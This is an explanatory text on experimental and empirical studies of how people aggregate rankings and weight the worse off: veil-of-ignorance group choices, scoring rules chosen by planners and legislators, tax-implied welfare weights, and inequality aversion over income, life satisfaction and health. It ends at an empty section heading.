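Harsanyi and Rawls each worked out alone what people would choose behind a veil, and they reached different answers. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, argue that no single person can predict how a varied group would balance its members' interests, so they put groups of five students in a laboratory to find out. The students read about four principles:

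- Maximize the lowest income, which stood for Rawls's difference principle.
- Maximize the average income, which stood for Harsanyi's view.
- Maximize the average income, but guarantee everyone a minimum that the group sets (a floor constraint).
- Maximize the average income, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes to an amount that the group sets.

After passing a test on the principles, each student used them to make four choices for real money. One of the choices was between these distributions of annual income:

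| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $14,800 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $12,500 | $19,200 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $8,000 | $23,550 |
| 4 | $26,000 | $11,000 | $20,900 |

Maximizing the lowest income selects distribution 1, and maximizing the average selects distribution 3. A guaranteed minimum of $10,000 rules out distribution 3 and selects distribution 4, while a minimum of $12,000 selects distribution 2. Each student then drew a slip that assigned them to one of five income classes, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what they would have earned under the other principles.

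The five students then had to choose one principle together, for higher stakes and without seeing the distributions it would apply to. They talked for about 25 minutes on average, could propose principles of their own, and voted by secret ballot. If they all agreed, their principle determined which distributions they could be paid from, and chance determined each student's place. If they didn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. A few groups decided by majority vote instead. The 88 groups chose as follows:

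| Principle | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 63 | 72% |
| Highest average | 10 | 11% |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 | 8% |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 1 | 1% |
| No agreement | 7 | 8% |

Among the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78% chose a guaranteed minimum. Another seven groups failed to agree, all of them in Warsaw, where Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa repeated the experiment while Poland was under communist rule. The Warsaw researchers ended each session at the first deadlock, whereas groups in Canada and the United States could keep talking. Nine of the twelve Warsaw groups that agreed chose a guaranteed minimum.

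Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether the result held under different designs. In one variant, students started the group stage with a $40 credit and chose a principle for distributing losses. Because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected this to draw attention to the worst outcome. But none of the 22 groups chose maximin, and six chose the highest average. In another variant, the instructions never mentioned justice, and four of six groups still chose a guaranteed minimum. In a third, 18 groups knew they would earn their incomes by doing a task, but didn't know what it was (correcting spelling mistakes). Fifteen chose a guaranteed minimum.

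The result also doesn't seem to come from the discussions. Students ranked the four principles before talking, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer scored each principle from 30 for first place to 0 for last. In the groups that later chose a guaranteed minimum, that principle already averaged 24.7, compared with 16.3 for the highest-average principle and 7.9 for maximin.

### How much did the groups agree on?

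The groups that chose a guaranteed minimum set it anywhere from $2,000 to $24,000, with a median of $12,000. The effect of the principle depends on that level. It maximizes the average if the minimum is too low to have any effect. When no distribution could provide the chosen minimum, the group received the distribution with the highest minimum under the instructions, which is what maximin selects. In the table of four distributions, any minimum above $12,500 selects the same distribution as maximin, and roughly a third of the groups set theirs that high. Some groups that voted against maximin might therefore have ended up with the incomes it recommends.

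Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute the choice of principle to impartial reasoning and the choice of the guaranteed minimum's amount to bargaining. Students' backgrounds didn't predict which principle a group chose, but a group's location and its members' attitudes to redistribution together explained 57% of the variation in the amounts. The Warsaw groups set an average minimum of $19,733, while the averages at the three North American universities were between $10,269 and $11,272. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's interpretation is reasonable, but it limits the practical value of agreement on a principle, because a government that has adopted a guaranteed minimum still has to set the amount, and that decision largely determines who pays and who receives.

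The votes are also weaker evidence against Harsanyi than they look, because his rule maximizes average utility, not average income. In the three-person income example, cautious observers chose Policy B despite its lower average income. A guaranteed minimum of $20,000 also selects B, because Policy A leaves one person with $10,000. A student who voted for a guaranteed minimum may therefore have been maximizing expected utility.

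The students' explanations show concern for both others and themselves. One wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry". Another liked a guaranteed minimum because "you're not going to walk away empty". Since the students were choosing their own pay, their votes can't show how much of the support for a minimum came from wanting insurance and how much from wanting fairness. Ambuehl and Bernheim report that in other experiments, people put behind a veil have tended to make utilitarian choices. The guaranteed minimum may thus have been popular partly because the students were offered it as one of a few named principles.

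### Scoring rules

Planners who decide for other people have no reason to insure themselves. Ambuehl and Bernheim gave planners only the order in which each member of a group ranked the options, which is the information that Arrow's theorem allows. Many of the rules they could follow with this information are scoring rules, which give an option points for its place in each person's ranking and select the option with the most points. With three options, we can give 1 point for first place and 0 for last, so the rule depends only on s, the points for second place.

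- If s = 0, only first places count. This is the plurality rule, which many countries use in elections.
- If s = 1/2, a second place is worth exactly halfway between first and last. This is the Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781.
- If s = 1, first and second places count the same, so the winner is the option with the fewest last places. This is the antiplurality rule.

Suppose three of five people rank the options x, y, z and the other two rank them z, y, x. All five rank y second, so it gets 5s points, where s is the number of points for each second-place ranking.

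| Rule | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (s = 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 | x |
| Borda (s = 0.5) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | x |
| s = 0.7 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | y |
| Antiplurality (s = 1) | 3 | 5 | 2 | y |

The compromise, y, wins if s is above 0.6. When s is above 1/2, moving someone up from last place to second adds more points than moving someone from second to first.

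Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, preferred to choose the option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. In the example, that option is x, which beats both y and z by three votes to two. Condorcet objected that Borda's method lets opinions about a third candidate, Jack, affect the choice between Peter and Paul. Arrow's independence condition later ruled out that kind of influence.

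### What planners chose for strangers

In the 2021 version of their study, Ambuehl and Bernheim recruited 405 Swiss students in Zurich as planners. Each planner decided how to divide five jobs among five online workers, who would each earn $15. The jobs included labeling 400 images and checking 400 tweets for hate speech. Planners saw how the workers ranked three ways to divide the jobs, but the divisions appeared only as abstract symbols, so planners couldn't overrule a worker whose dislike of a job seemed mistaken. One planner in four had a real group of workers. Planners didn't know which of their decisions, if any, would count, so those who cared about the workers had a reason to take every decision seriously.

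Each planner decided for 17 different combinations of rankings, which Ambuehl and Bernheim had selected because well-known rules disagree about them. Ten combinations set an option that would beat both others in majority votes against a compromise that wins only if s is high enough. The planners' choices show how much they would give up for a compromise:

| The compromise wins if s is above | Planners who chose it |
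|---|---|
| 1/3 | 86% |
| 1/2 | 63–75% |
| 3/5 | 61% |
| 2/3 | 39–43% |
| 3/4 | 25–29% |
| 4/5 | 29% |

The ranges cover different combinations with the same threshold. In the example with x, y and z, 61% of planners chose y, which nobody ranked first, over the majority's favourite. Fewer than half chose the compromise once doing so required an s above 2/3. Most planners thus gave extra weight to avoiding last places, but only a minority cared almost only about that.

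To match each planner with a rule, Ambuehl and Bernheim listed 22 rules and calculated how likely each was to produce that planner's 17 choices. They assumed that planners follow their rule most of the time and otherwise pick at random. They also included spiteful versions of the rules, which reverse everyone's ranking, but almost no planner fitted one.

For 62.5% of planners, the best match was a scoring rule with s above 1/2. The two most common rules, Borda and near-antiplurality (s above 4/5), together accounted for 30–40% of planners. Fewer than 5% followed Condorcet's majority rule, and about 1% followed plurality. Majority votes can form a cycle with no clear winner. When Ambuehl and Bernheim allowed for every way of choosing a winner in those cases, the share for majority rule rose to 10.6%.

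With so many candidate rules, some will fit almost any planner fairly well, but 42% of planners matched their rule in all 17 choices. On average, planners behaved as if they had chosen at random in only 1.7 of the 17. Ambuehl and Bernheim also looked for groups of planners whose choices were more like one another's than like those of any rule on the list. The largest such group contained just under 5% of planners, and its rule differed from near-antiplurality in a single case.

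A test with four options separates majority rule from scoring rules more sharply. In one combination, option A had two first places, one second, one third and one last, while option B had two first places, two seconds and one last. Any scoring rule that gives more points for each higher place would therefore rank B above A. Majority rule would select A, because three of the five workers preferred it to B and it would also have beaten the other two options. 21% of planners chose A, and 69% chose B.

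### Why the majority often loses

Another part of the experiment shows that planners didn't reject majorities as such. Suppose three workers rank the options B, A, C, a fourth ranks them A, B, C, and the fifth ranks them A, C, B. A majority prefers B to A, but 63% of planners chose A, which nobody ranked last. Ambuehl and Bernheim then made C unavailable and showed planners either the full rankings or only how the workers ranked A and B.

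| What planners saw | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| All three options available | 63% | 37% |
| C unavailable, but still shown in the rankings | 57% | 43% |
| C removed from the rankings as well | 1% | 99% |

When planners knew only that three people preferred B and two preferred A, nearly all sided with the majority. They chose differently when they could see that one person liked B even less than C. They probably took B's last place, below an option that most people disliked, as a sign of strong dislike, and so estimated how much each person stood to lose even though they had been told only the rankings.

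The planners therefore violated Arrow's independence condition, but they weren't necessarily confused. If the sizes of people's gains and losses matter, people's opinions about C may be useful evidence of those sizes. The planners' choices give little support to the view that fairness requires Arrow's condition, though an analyst might still prefer a rule that doesn't depend on guesses about how strongly people feel.

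Ambuehl and Bernheim also asked planners how much they thought workers would have to be paid to do their first-, second- and third-ranked jobs. The planners' answers were related to the scoring rules they used, but didn't fully explain them. The December 2024 revision of the study, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, keeps the interpretation that people use ranks partly as evidence about utility, but also seem to care about the ranks themselves. It also repeats the main finding that most people put more weight on sparing others their last choice than on giving them their first.

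### Different tasks and different countries

Planners with stable views about fairness should follow similar rules when they decide about something else. The same 405 students therefore also chose, on behalf of five citizens, which of Switzerland's five largest parties would get 30 francs, again without knowing which party was which. The share of planners whose rule had an s above 1/2 was 13.6 percentage points lower for the donations than for the jobs, while rules that behave like plurality or majority rule were about 6 points more common. Planners may feel that majorities have a better claim to decide in politics, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

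Ambuehl and Bernheim then used each planner's rule for the jobs to predict that planner's political choices, and vice versa. A prediction scored 1 if the rule selected a single option and the planner chose it, and less if the rule allowed ties.

| | Jobs predicting donations | Donations predicting jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own rule | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| A rule drawn at random from those that planners used | 0.65 | 0.70 |
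| Random choice | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Most of the improvement over random choice comes from cases where any sensible rule would predict well. The extra 0.11 from knowing the individual planner's rule is better evidence of a stable personal view. The effect is real but moderate, and it comes from two tasks that the same people did in one sitting with the same kind of display.

In a further experiment, members of the general public in the United States and Sweden faced similar choices about donations to well-known charities. The two countries had very similar mixtures of rules, which also resembled the mixture among the Zurich students, even though Sweden redistributes far more income. Ambuehl and Bernheim suggest that policies may differ because of history, institutions or beliefs about how the economy works. The two publics combine people's rankings in similar ways, but they may still disagree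 about what the rich owe the poor.

### German legislators

Legislators make decisions for whole societies, which students don't normally do. In *Politicians’ Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) argue that legislators' values are hard to judge from their votes in parliament, because those votes also reflect strategy and party pressure. So in 2021 they invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to an anonymous experiment, and 423 (16.3%) responded.

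Each legislator saw how five citizens ranked three political foundations, and chose which foundation would receive €30. One foundation has links to trade unions, another campaigns against wasteful public spending, and the third promotes a market economy. The legislators saw the foundations only as A, B and C, so they couldn't favour their political allies. They made this choice for six combinations of rankings, including the one in which three people rank the options x, y, z and two rank them z, y, x. Each legislator had a 10% chance of being paired with real citizens or with someone in a separate part of the study.

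The legislators put much more weight on avoiding last choices than on granting first choices. This tendency was strongest in centrist parties and weakest in the parties furthest to the left and right.

Legislators might have made such choices because they thought a second choice was nearly as good as a first. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore asked the legislators how much they thought citizens would pay to have the money go to their first, second or last choice, or to prevent it. A planner who added up these amounts would have sided with the majority far more often than the legislators did. The legislators' choices fit better with a sum in which each extra euro of benefit to a person counts for less the more that person already benefits.

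Suppose a legislator believes that people would pay €10 for their first choice, €4 for their second and nothing for their last. With the rankings above, x is worth €30 in total and y only €20, so a utilitarian who adds these amounts selects x. If we take the square root of each amount before adding, x scores 9.5 and y, the compromise, wins with 10.

The diminishing utility of money can hardly explain such a curve, since an amount as small as €10 barely changes anyone's wealth. Ambuehl and colleagues think the curve reflects a wish to reduce inequality in utility, and their result is some evidence that legislators depart from the utilitarian rule of adding up utilities. But legislators may also have cared about ranks for their own sake, as the Zurich planners seem to have done. They also had no financial reason to estimate the citizens' payments carefully, because the researchers didn't pay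 them for accurate guesses, worrying that this might look like bribery.

The public chose much as the legislators did. Ambuehl and colleagues gave the same six decisions to 619 people who resembled the legislators in age, sex, education and political leaning, and to a representative sample of 735 German adults. The distribution of choices did not differ significantly between legislators and the public, even though the samples were large enough to detect a fairly small difference.

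When paid for accurate guesses about how others had chosen, members of the public underestimated how often both politicians and fellow citizens would favour a compromise. Participants who could delegate their own decision were also very reluctant to give it to a politician, whatever they thought the politician would choose. People may therefore object to who chooses a rule even when they would choose a similar one themselves.

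The low response rate is a reason for caution. Legislators who took part were more likely to be over 60, to have a degree and to hold a directly elected seat. Ambuehl and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and party, but couldn't adjust for an unusual interest in fairness or research. The sample did include at least 43 members of each of the six main parties, which is somewhat reassuring.

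### Asking about voting rules directly

All these planners revealed a rule by choosing outcomes, but other researchers have asked people to choose between voting procedures. Ambuehl and Bernheim list studies by Engelmann and Grüner and by Hoffmann and Renes, both from 2017, and a later one by Engelmann and others, in which participants compared at most five procedures. Someone might choose a procedure because it treats voters with respect or is hard to abuse. These are good reasons to choose a procedure, but we can't infer from them which outcome the person thinks is best for the group.

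In 2005, Kara and Sertel used outcomes instead, much as Ambuehl and Bernheim later did. They looked for only three rules, including those of Borda and Condorcet, and asked about four hypothetical combinations of rankings. Weber (2017) studied how many votes delegates should have in an assembly like the European Union's when they represent groups of different sizes.

Experts have also voted on voting rules. Jean-François Laslier reported in 2012 that 22 voting theorists had considered 18 procedures. The winner was approval voting, in which voters support as many options as they like and the option with the most support wins. The runner-up was instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and recounts the votes.

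These results don't contradict the planners' liking for compromise, because the experts also had to consider whether voters would be honest. In the earlier example with x, y and z, under a rule with s = 0.7, y wins with 3.5 points to 3 for x if everyone is honest. But if one of the three supporters of x pretends to like y least and reports x, z, y, then y falls to 2.8 points and x wins. If all three do this, z, their least preferred option, wins with 4.1 points.

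The Zurich planners did not have to consider manipulation, because they knew that the workers could not have influenced the choice by misreporting their rankings. In the 2024 revision, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that procedures that are hard to manipulate tend to produce outcomes people find unattractive. So even if a population agreed on the best outcome for every set of honest rankings, it might reasonably use a different rule for its elections.

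### What the tasks leave out

The experiments provide fairly good evidence for one widely shared attitude. Most participants cared about how badly the least satisfied people did, but few gave those people absolute priority when they could see how much everyone else would lose. This held for students deciding about their own pay and for legislators deciding about strangers. However, an analyst needs a formula, and this tendency is too general to supply one. The two most common rules among the Zurich planners, Borda and near-antiplurality, select different options in the example with x, y and z.

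The agreement may also depend on how little participants knew. Many people think it matters why someone is badly off, but a planner who sees only symbols and rankings can't reward effort or correct for bad luck. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students discussed who deserved help, and some wanted to distinguish people who couldn't work from people who wouldn't. The principles they voted on made no such distinction. Hiding why people are badly off helps researchers isolate the rule, but a rule that participants accept without this information may lose support once they have it.

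Rankings also don't show how much is at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen argued that a planner who evaluates policies may need more information than rankings, even if rankings are enough for a voting procedure. In the experiment with an unavailable option, when planners saw only that three people preferred one option and two preferred the other, 99% sided with the three. If the same planners had seen only the five children's rankings in David Pearce's example, they would presumably have given the healthy children their extra toys and let the sick child die.

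## How much extra weight do people give to the worse off?

A planner who compares policies that affect incomes, health or happiness needs to know how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. The Zurich planners' choices can't show this, because the planners saw only how people ranked the options. Some economists infer it from the taxes and benefits a country already has. Others ask members of the public, or give them money to divide between strangers.

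### Weights implied by the tax schedule

Suppose a government cuts taxes by $1 for everyone with an income near some level. This can cost the government more or less than $1 per person, because the cut also changes how much people earn, and so how much tax they pay. *Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren, 2019) estimates this cost at each income level from all US income tax returns for 2012 and existing research on how people respond to taxes. Giving low earners another $1 costs about $1.15, because some adjust their earnings to get a larger tax credit. For high earners, the cost is about $0.65, because lower rates lead them to earn more taxable income.

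Suppose the government takes $1 from a high earner. That raises $0.65, which is enough to give a low earner 0.65/1.15 = $0.57. A planner who valued the 57 cents more than the high earner's dollar would raise taxes at the top, and one who valued it less would cut them. So a planner who leaves the schedule alone must value the two equally, which means counting a dollar to the low earner 1.15/0.65 = 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the high earner.

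This method finds the weights that would make existing taxes optimal, reversing Mirrlees's approach of starting from a welfare formula and looking for the best taxes. Economists call the results inverse-optimum weights. Hendren estimates that the poor get 1.5 to 2 times the weight of the rich, with weights above 1 for incomes below about $43,000 and below 1 for higher incomes.

Hendren argues that these weights are useful even to someone who thinks the tax schedule is unfair, because they repair Kaldor's compensation test. Suppose a project brings high earners $1.50 for every $1 it costs low earners. It passes Kaldor's test, since the gainers could repay the losers and keep 50 cents. It fails with Hendren's weights, because the gain is worth 1.50 × 0.65 = $0.98 and the loss $1.15. A government that wanted to help high earners at low earners' expense could do better through the tax system.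 Taking $1 from low earners would save the government $1.15, enough to pay for tax cuts worth $1.77 to high earners.

This improves on Kaldor's test, which ignores the cost of moving money. But on this interpretation the weights measure that cost, not anyone's view of fairness. If high earners became more sensitive to taxes, their weight would fall even if everyone's values stayed the same.

### Can we read values from policy?

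To treat inverse-optimum weights as a society's values, we have to assume that the government chose its taxes by maximizing social welfare and knew how people would respond. The flat-tax formula from Saez and Stantcheva shows how much depends on those responses. If we solve it for g, which is lower the more the weights favour people with low incomes, we get

g = 1 − et/(1 − t),

where t is the tax rate and e measures how strongly earnings respond to it. For a flat tax of 40%, the results are:

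| Assumed response, e | Implied g |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | −0.33 |

Two economists looking at the same tax can therefore reach very different conclusions about how much the government cares about the poor. In the last row, g is negative. If e were 2, a lower tax rate would raise more revenue and leave taxpayers better off, so the 40% rate could be optimal only for a government that wanted to make some people worse off. A government that set this rate would more likely have made a mistake.

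In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) raise both problems as objections to using these weights to evaluate other policies. They add that politicians may respond to lobbying and laws may stay the same after public opinion changes.

The results also depend on what the weights apply to. LeGrand, Ragot and Rodrigues inferred a social welfare function from the American fiscal system of 1995 to 2007, and found that it gave the largest weight to people with high incomes and the smallest to people with low incomes. Hendren's weights are instead larger for people with low incomes. The results may differ partly because a social welfare function weights utilities, while Hendren weights dollars. Suppose utility is logarithmic and one person has ten times the income of another. If a dollar to the poorer person counts only 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the richer person, a unit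 of the richer person's utility must count about 5.6 times as much as a unit of the poorer person's.

A programme may also favour a group because its members benefit more, rather than because anyone thinks they matter more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate these two reasons for PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, by estimating how much each household gained from it. PROGRESA ranked indigenous households higher than others, but according to the project's summary of the published version, *What Do Policies Value?* (2026), these households benefited so much more that the ranking implied no extra weight for them. The implied values were similar to those that Mexican residents reported in a household survey. This agreement is encouraging for inferring values from policy, but establishing it required the survey.

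### Dividing money between strangers

In 2021 and 2022, Capozza and Srinivasan asked 3,957 Americans to redistribute money between pairs of people whose after-tax incomes ranged from $8,000 to $500,000. In the basic version, each person in a pair started with $1,500 from the researchers. Participants could move $500 from the richer person to the poorer one, or choose another transfer in which the amount taken usually differed from the amount given.

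Suppose a participant is indifferent between the $500 transfer and one that takes $1,375 from the richer person and gives $625 to the poorer one. The second option takes an extra $875 from the richer person to give an extra $125 to the poorer one. The participant therefore values a dollar to the richer person about 0.14 times (125/875) as much as a dollar to the poorer one. Participants made four choices for each pair to narrow down the point of indifference. Except in a hypothetical version, they knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly selected choice. The instructions didn't mention the government, so that opinions about how well it works wouldn't affect the answers.

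Capozza and Srinivasan then fitted a formula in which the weight on a dollar is proportional to income raised to a power, which they estimated at −0.34. They wrote that someone with twice the income gets a weight of 66 cents on the dollar. This looks like a slip, since 0.66 is 1 − 0.34, whereas their formula gives 2^(−0.34) = 0.79. Under the formula, someone on $8,000 gets about four times the weight of someone on $500,000.

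About 65% of participants gave more weight to people with lower incomes, and 35% to people with higher incomes. Republicans and people with above-median incomes favoured the poor less strongly, though Republicans still favoured them on average.

The estimate depends a great deal on how the researchers presented the choice:

| Version of the experiment | v | Weight on a dollar at twice the income |
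|---|---|---|
| First round: money taken from the richer person | −0.37 | 0.77 |
| The same, presented as gains for both people | −0.51 | 0.70 |
| Taken from the richer person, who always earns $500,000 | −0.10 | 0.93 |
| Presented as gains, and the richer person always earns $500,000 | −0.14 | 0.91 |
| Second round: money taken from the richer person | −0.53 | 0.69 |
| The same, with hypothetical money | −0.76 | 0.59 |
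| Income brackets shown instead of exact incomes | −0.07 | 0.95 |
| Income brackets, and participants might receive money themselves | −0.46 | 0.73 |

In most of the versions, one person in every pair earns $70,000. When everyone is compared with someone on $500,000 instead, the design itself makes the weights more equal, because the choices limit how strongly a participant can favour the poorer person in a pair. A participant who always reaches that limit gives the same weight to the person on $8,000 as to the person on $250,000. The effect of showing income brackets is harder to explain. The extra weight given to poorer people almost disappears when participants see a range instead of an exact income, which shouldn't happen if they have a fixed view about how much a poor person's dollar counts.

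### Do people want more redistribution than they get?

Capozza and Srinivasan summarize the public's view with the median participant in three of the eight versions, which puts v between −0.3 and −0.6. They compare this range with weights inferred from American taxes and transfers:

| Source of the weights | v | Weight on a dollar at twice the income |
|---|---|---|
| US income tax, from Hendren's estimates | −0.10 | 0.93 |
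| US transfer programmes | −0.27 | 0.83 |
| Public, lower end | −0.3 | 0.81 |
| Public, upper end | −0.6 | 0.66 |
| Common assumption in tax research | −1.0 | 0.50 |

On these figures, the public favours the poor three to six times as strongly as the tax schedule does, but less strongly than many economists assume. Capozza and Srinivasan calculate that the public's weights would justify an average marginal tax rate of 41% to 53%, compared with 28% now and 62% under the economists' usual assumption.

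The size of the gap depends on which versions are included. There is a good reason to leave out those that compare everyone with someone on $500,000. But the version with income brackets, in which participants had no money at stake, gave an average of −0.07, and anyone relying on it would conclude that the public is content with the present tax schedule. Other evidence does point to a gap, since 67% of participants in the second round said, when asked directly, that they wanted more redistribution than the present system provides.

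One possible explanation is that politicians give more weight to the views of the rich. Capozza and Srinivasan find that this could account for 44% to 58% of the gap. They got this range by searching for the degree of influence at each income level that would best close the gap, so they haven't shown that unequal influence actually explains this much of it.

In *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, Rodemeier and Sun (2026) find a similar gap in transfer experiments with Americans but explain it differently. They report that people across the political spectrum care strongly about the poor but dislike redistribution through the government. Liberals worry that officials will misuse the money, and conservatives object to taxation on principle.

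An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments, seems to describe the same project. In one test, people choose between giving a family $1,000 tax-free and giving it $2,000 taxed at 45%. The second option gives the family $1,100 and the Treasury $900, so anyone who chooses the first accepts less for the family to keep money away from the government. The entry reports that many people in an earlier round preferred to give poor recipients less when giving them more also meant giving more to the Treasury.

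If this explanation is right, a planner can't simply put the public's weights into a tax formula, because that would ignore people's views about who is allowed to take the money and use only their views about who should have it.

In *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) registered a follow-up study with a planned 2,000 Americans. Participants can leave incomes as they are, which the original study didn't allow. They also planned to repeat the questions after four weeks to see whether people's weights are stable. The registration lists no results.

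### Weights on life satisfaction

Layard and Oparina asked about life satisfaction instead of money. People rate it from 0 to 10, and the researchers treat the ratings as utilities. They told respondents to suppose that raising someone from 2 to 3 is worth 100 units. Respondents then used a dial from 0 to 100 to value a one-point gain from each higher level. The table compares the median answers with an isoelastic formula that uses Layard and Oparina's estimate of inequality aversion for life satisfaction, α = 0.48.

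| Gain in life satisfaction | Median answer | Formula with α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

Under the formula, a small gain to someone with a life satisfaction of 2 counts (8/2)^0.48 = 1.9 times as much as the same gain to someone at 8. If one policy raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9 at the same cost, a planner who used this weight would choose the first, while one who simply added up life satisfaction would choose the second. The first policy is preferred when the exponent, α, is above about 0.29.

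Respondents who were very satisfied with their own lives gave less priority to people at the bottom. Among those who rated their lives at 10, α was only 0.14. People with higher household incomes were slightly more averse to inequality in life satisfaction than people with lower incomes. But when money was at stake, richer Americans gave the poor less priority. Perhaps people are less averse to inequality in things they have plenty of.

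Many respondents struggled with the questions. Among those who said the questions made no sense at all, α was −0.10, because they tended to give every gain the same value. It was 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. Layard and Oparina reasonably suggest that the overall figure may understate how much the public cares about inequality. But more educated respondents found the questions clearer, so excluding the confused answers would give educated people more influence over the result.

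People appear to give the worse off much more extra weight when they are asked about gambles than they do in Layard and Oparina's survey. Crispin Cooper and three co-authors offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, their answers imply that raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how the researchers combine them. In the survey, it is worth more than 50. Answers about gambles reflect caution about risk as well as any concern for fairness, which may explain some of the difference.

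### Weights on health

Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between two health programmes. The programmes affect two groups, who can expect 74 and 62 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Programme A adds 7 years for the healthier group and 3 for the less healthy group. Programme B adds 3 years for the healthier group, while its benefit to the less healthy group falls from 8 years in the first question to 2 in the last.

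People who want the most total health switch from B to A once B adds less than 7 years for the less healthy group. The median respondent chose B when it added 5 years but A when it added 4. If this person is indifferent at 4.5 years, they would accept a total gain of 7.5 years instead of 10 to help the less healthy group. The corresponding inequality aversion parameter for health is 5.36, so a small gain to someone in the less healthy group counts (74/62)^5.36 = 2.6 times as much as the same gain to someone in the healthier group.

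This is a coarse measurement. If the median respondent had switched one question later, the parameter would have been 10.95 and the weight 6.9.

Robson and colleagues then repeated the questions but labelled the groups as the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median parameter was again 5.36. Among respondents whose income weights the researchers could calculate, about 52% treated the labelled groups like the anonymous ones, 31% gave the poor more priority when the groups were labelled, and 18% gave them less. So most people who care about unequal health don't seem to be thinking mainly about unequal incomes.

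The main analysis uses only 472 of the 1,101 respondents because the others failed at least one check on comprehension, speed or consistency. Robson and colleagues reweighted the remaining answers to match the Dutch population by age, sex and education, but this can't correct for any differences in values between people who passed the checks and people who didn't.

### People who reject transfers to the poor

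Most formulas for social welfare satisfy the transfer principle, which Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton introduced in the early twentieth century. It implies that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if none is lost in the transfer and the two don't end up further apart. Every isoelastic formula with a positive α satisfies it.

Many people don't accept the principle. In a French study, up to 60% of respondents rejected standard transfers from richer to poorer people. The 35% of Americans who gave more weight to higher incomes also seem to reject it, but the experiment's design makes their answers hard to interpret. The first choice for each pair was between moving $500 and moving $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one. Someone who thinks a dollar counts the same in anybody's hands has no reason to prefer either option but had to pick one, and the researchers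 then classified them as favouring the richer or the poorer person. Capozza and Srinivasan suggest that some of the 35% are libertarians who want to undo past redistribution.

People can also reject particular transfers because they care about the poorest. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 4, 7 and 10, and we move 1 from the third person to the second. The incomes become 1, 5, 6 and 10. Under the transfer principle, this is an improvement, but the poorest person gains nothing and is now further behind the second. Someone who thinks inequality is mainly about being left behind might reasonably call the new distribution worse.

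Not all such answers are errors. An analyst who fits an isoelastic formula with one positive α to the whole population assumes that the transfer principle is correct, so the answers of people who reject it only lower the estimate of α.

### Why the parameters can't be compared directly

The three studies report parameters of 0.34, 0.48 and 5.36. It would be natural to conclude that people care far more about inequality in health than about inequality in income or life satisfaction, but the implied weights are much closer together:

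| Study | Parameter applies to | Parameter | People compared | Extra weight on the worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capozza and Srinivasan | after-tax income | 0.34 | $35,000 and $70,000 | 1.3 times |
| Layard and Oparina | life satisfaction | 0.48 | 2 and 8 | 1.9 times |
| Robson and colleagues | healthy years | 5.36 | 62 and 74 | 2.6 times |

The formula depends on ratios. A life satisfaction of 8 is four times as high as 2, but 74 healthy years is only 19% more than 62, so health needs a much larger parameter to produce a substantial weight. If we applied the Dutch parameter to life satisfaction, a gain to someone at 2 would count nearly 1,700 times as much as a gain to someone at 8. If we applied the British parameter to health, the less healthy group's gains would count only 9% more than the healthier group's.

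The proportions depend in turn on where the scale starts. If we counted only healthy years after age 50, the two Dutch groups would have 12 and 24. A parameter of about 1.4 would then produce the same weight of 2.6, with no change in any respondent's opinion.

A parameter for income also means something different from one for utility, because it includes the diminishing utility of money. The American participants' weights seem too small to reflect even this effect. The US government's withdrawn guidance assumed that doubling someone's income cuts the utility of an extra dollar to 0.38 of what it was. The participants cut the weight on that dollar only to 0.79. If they shared the government's assumption, they were giving a unit of the richer person's utility about twice as much weight as a unit of the poorer person's.

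This is the opposite of what Layard and Oparina found for life satisfaction in the UK. The participants may have thought that money remains more useful to the rich than the guidance assumed, or that people with high incomes deserve to keep their money. We can't tell which explanation is right from a weight on dollars, so an analyst who needs weights on utility can't take them from an income study.

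Estimates can also differ between studies of the same good. Layard and Oparina report that when people judge transfers between individuals, estimates of aversion to income inequality usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5. When people choose between whole societies with different income distributions, the estimates range from 1 to more than 3.

### What the analyst still decides

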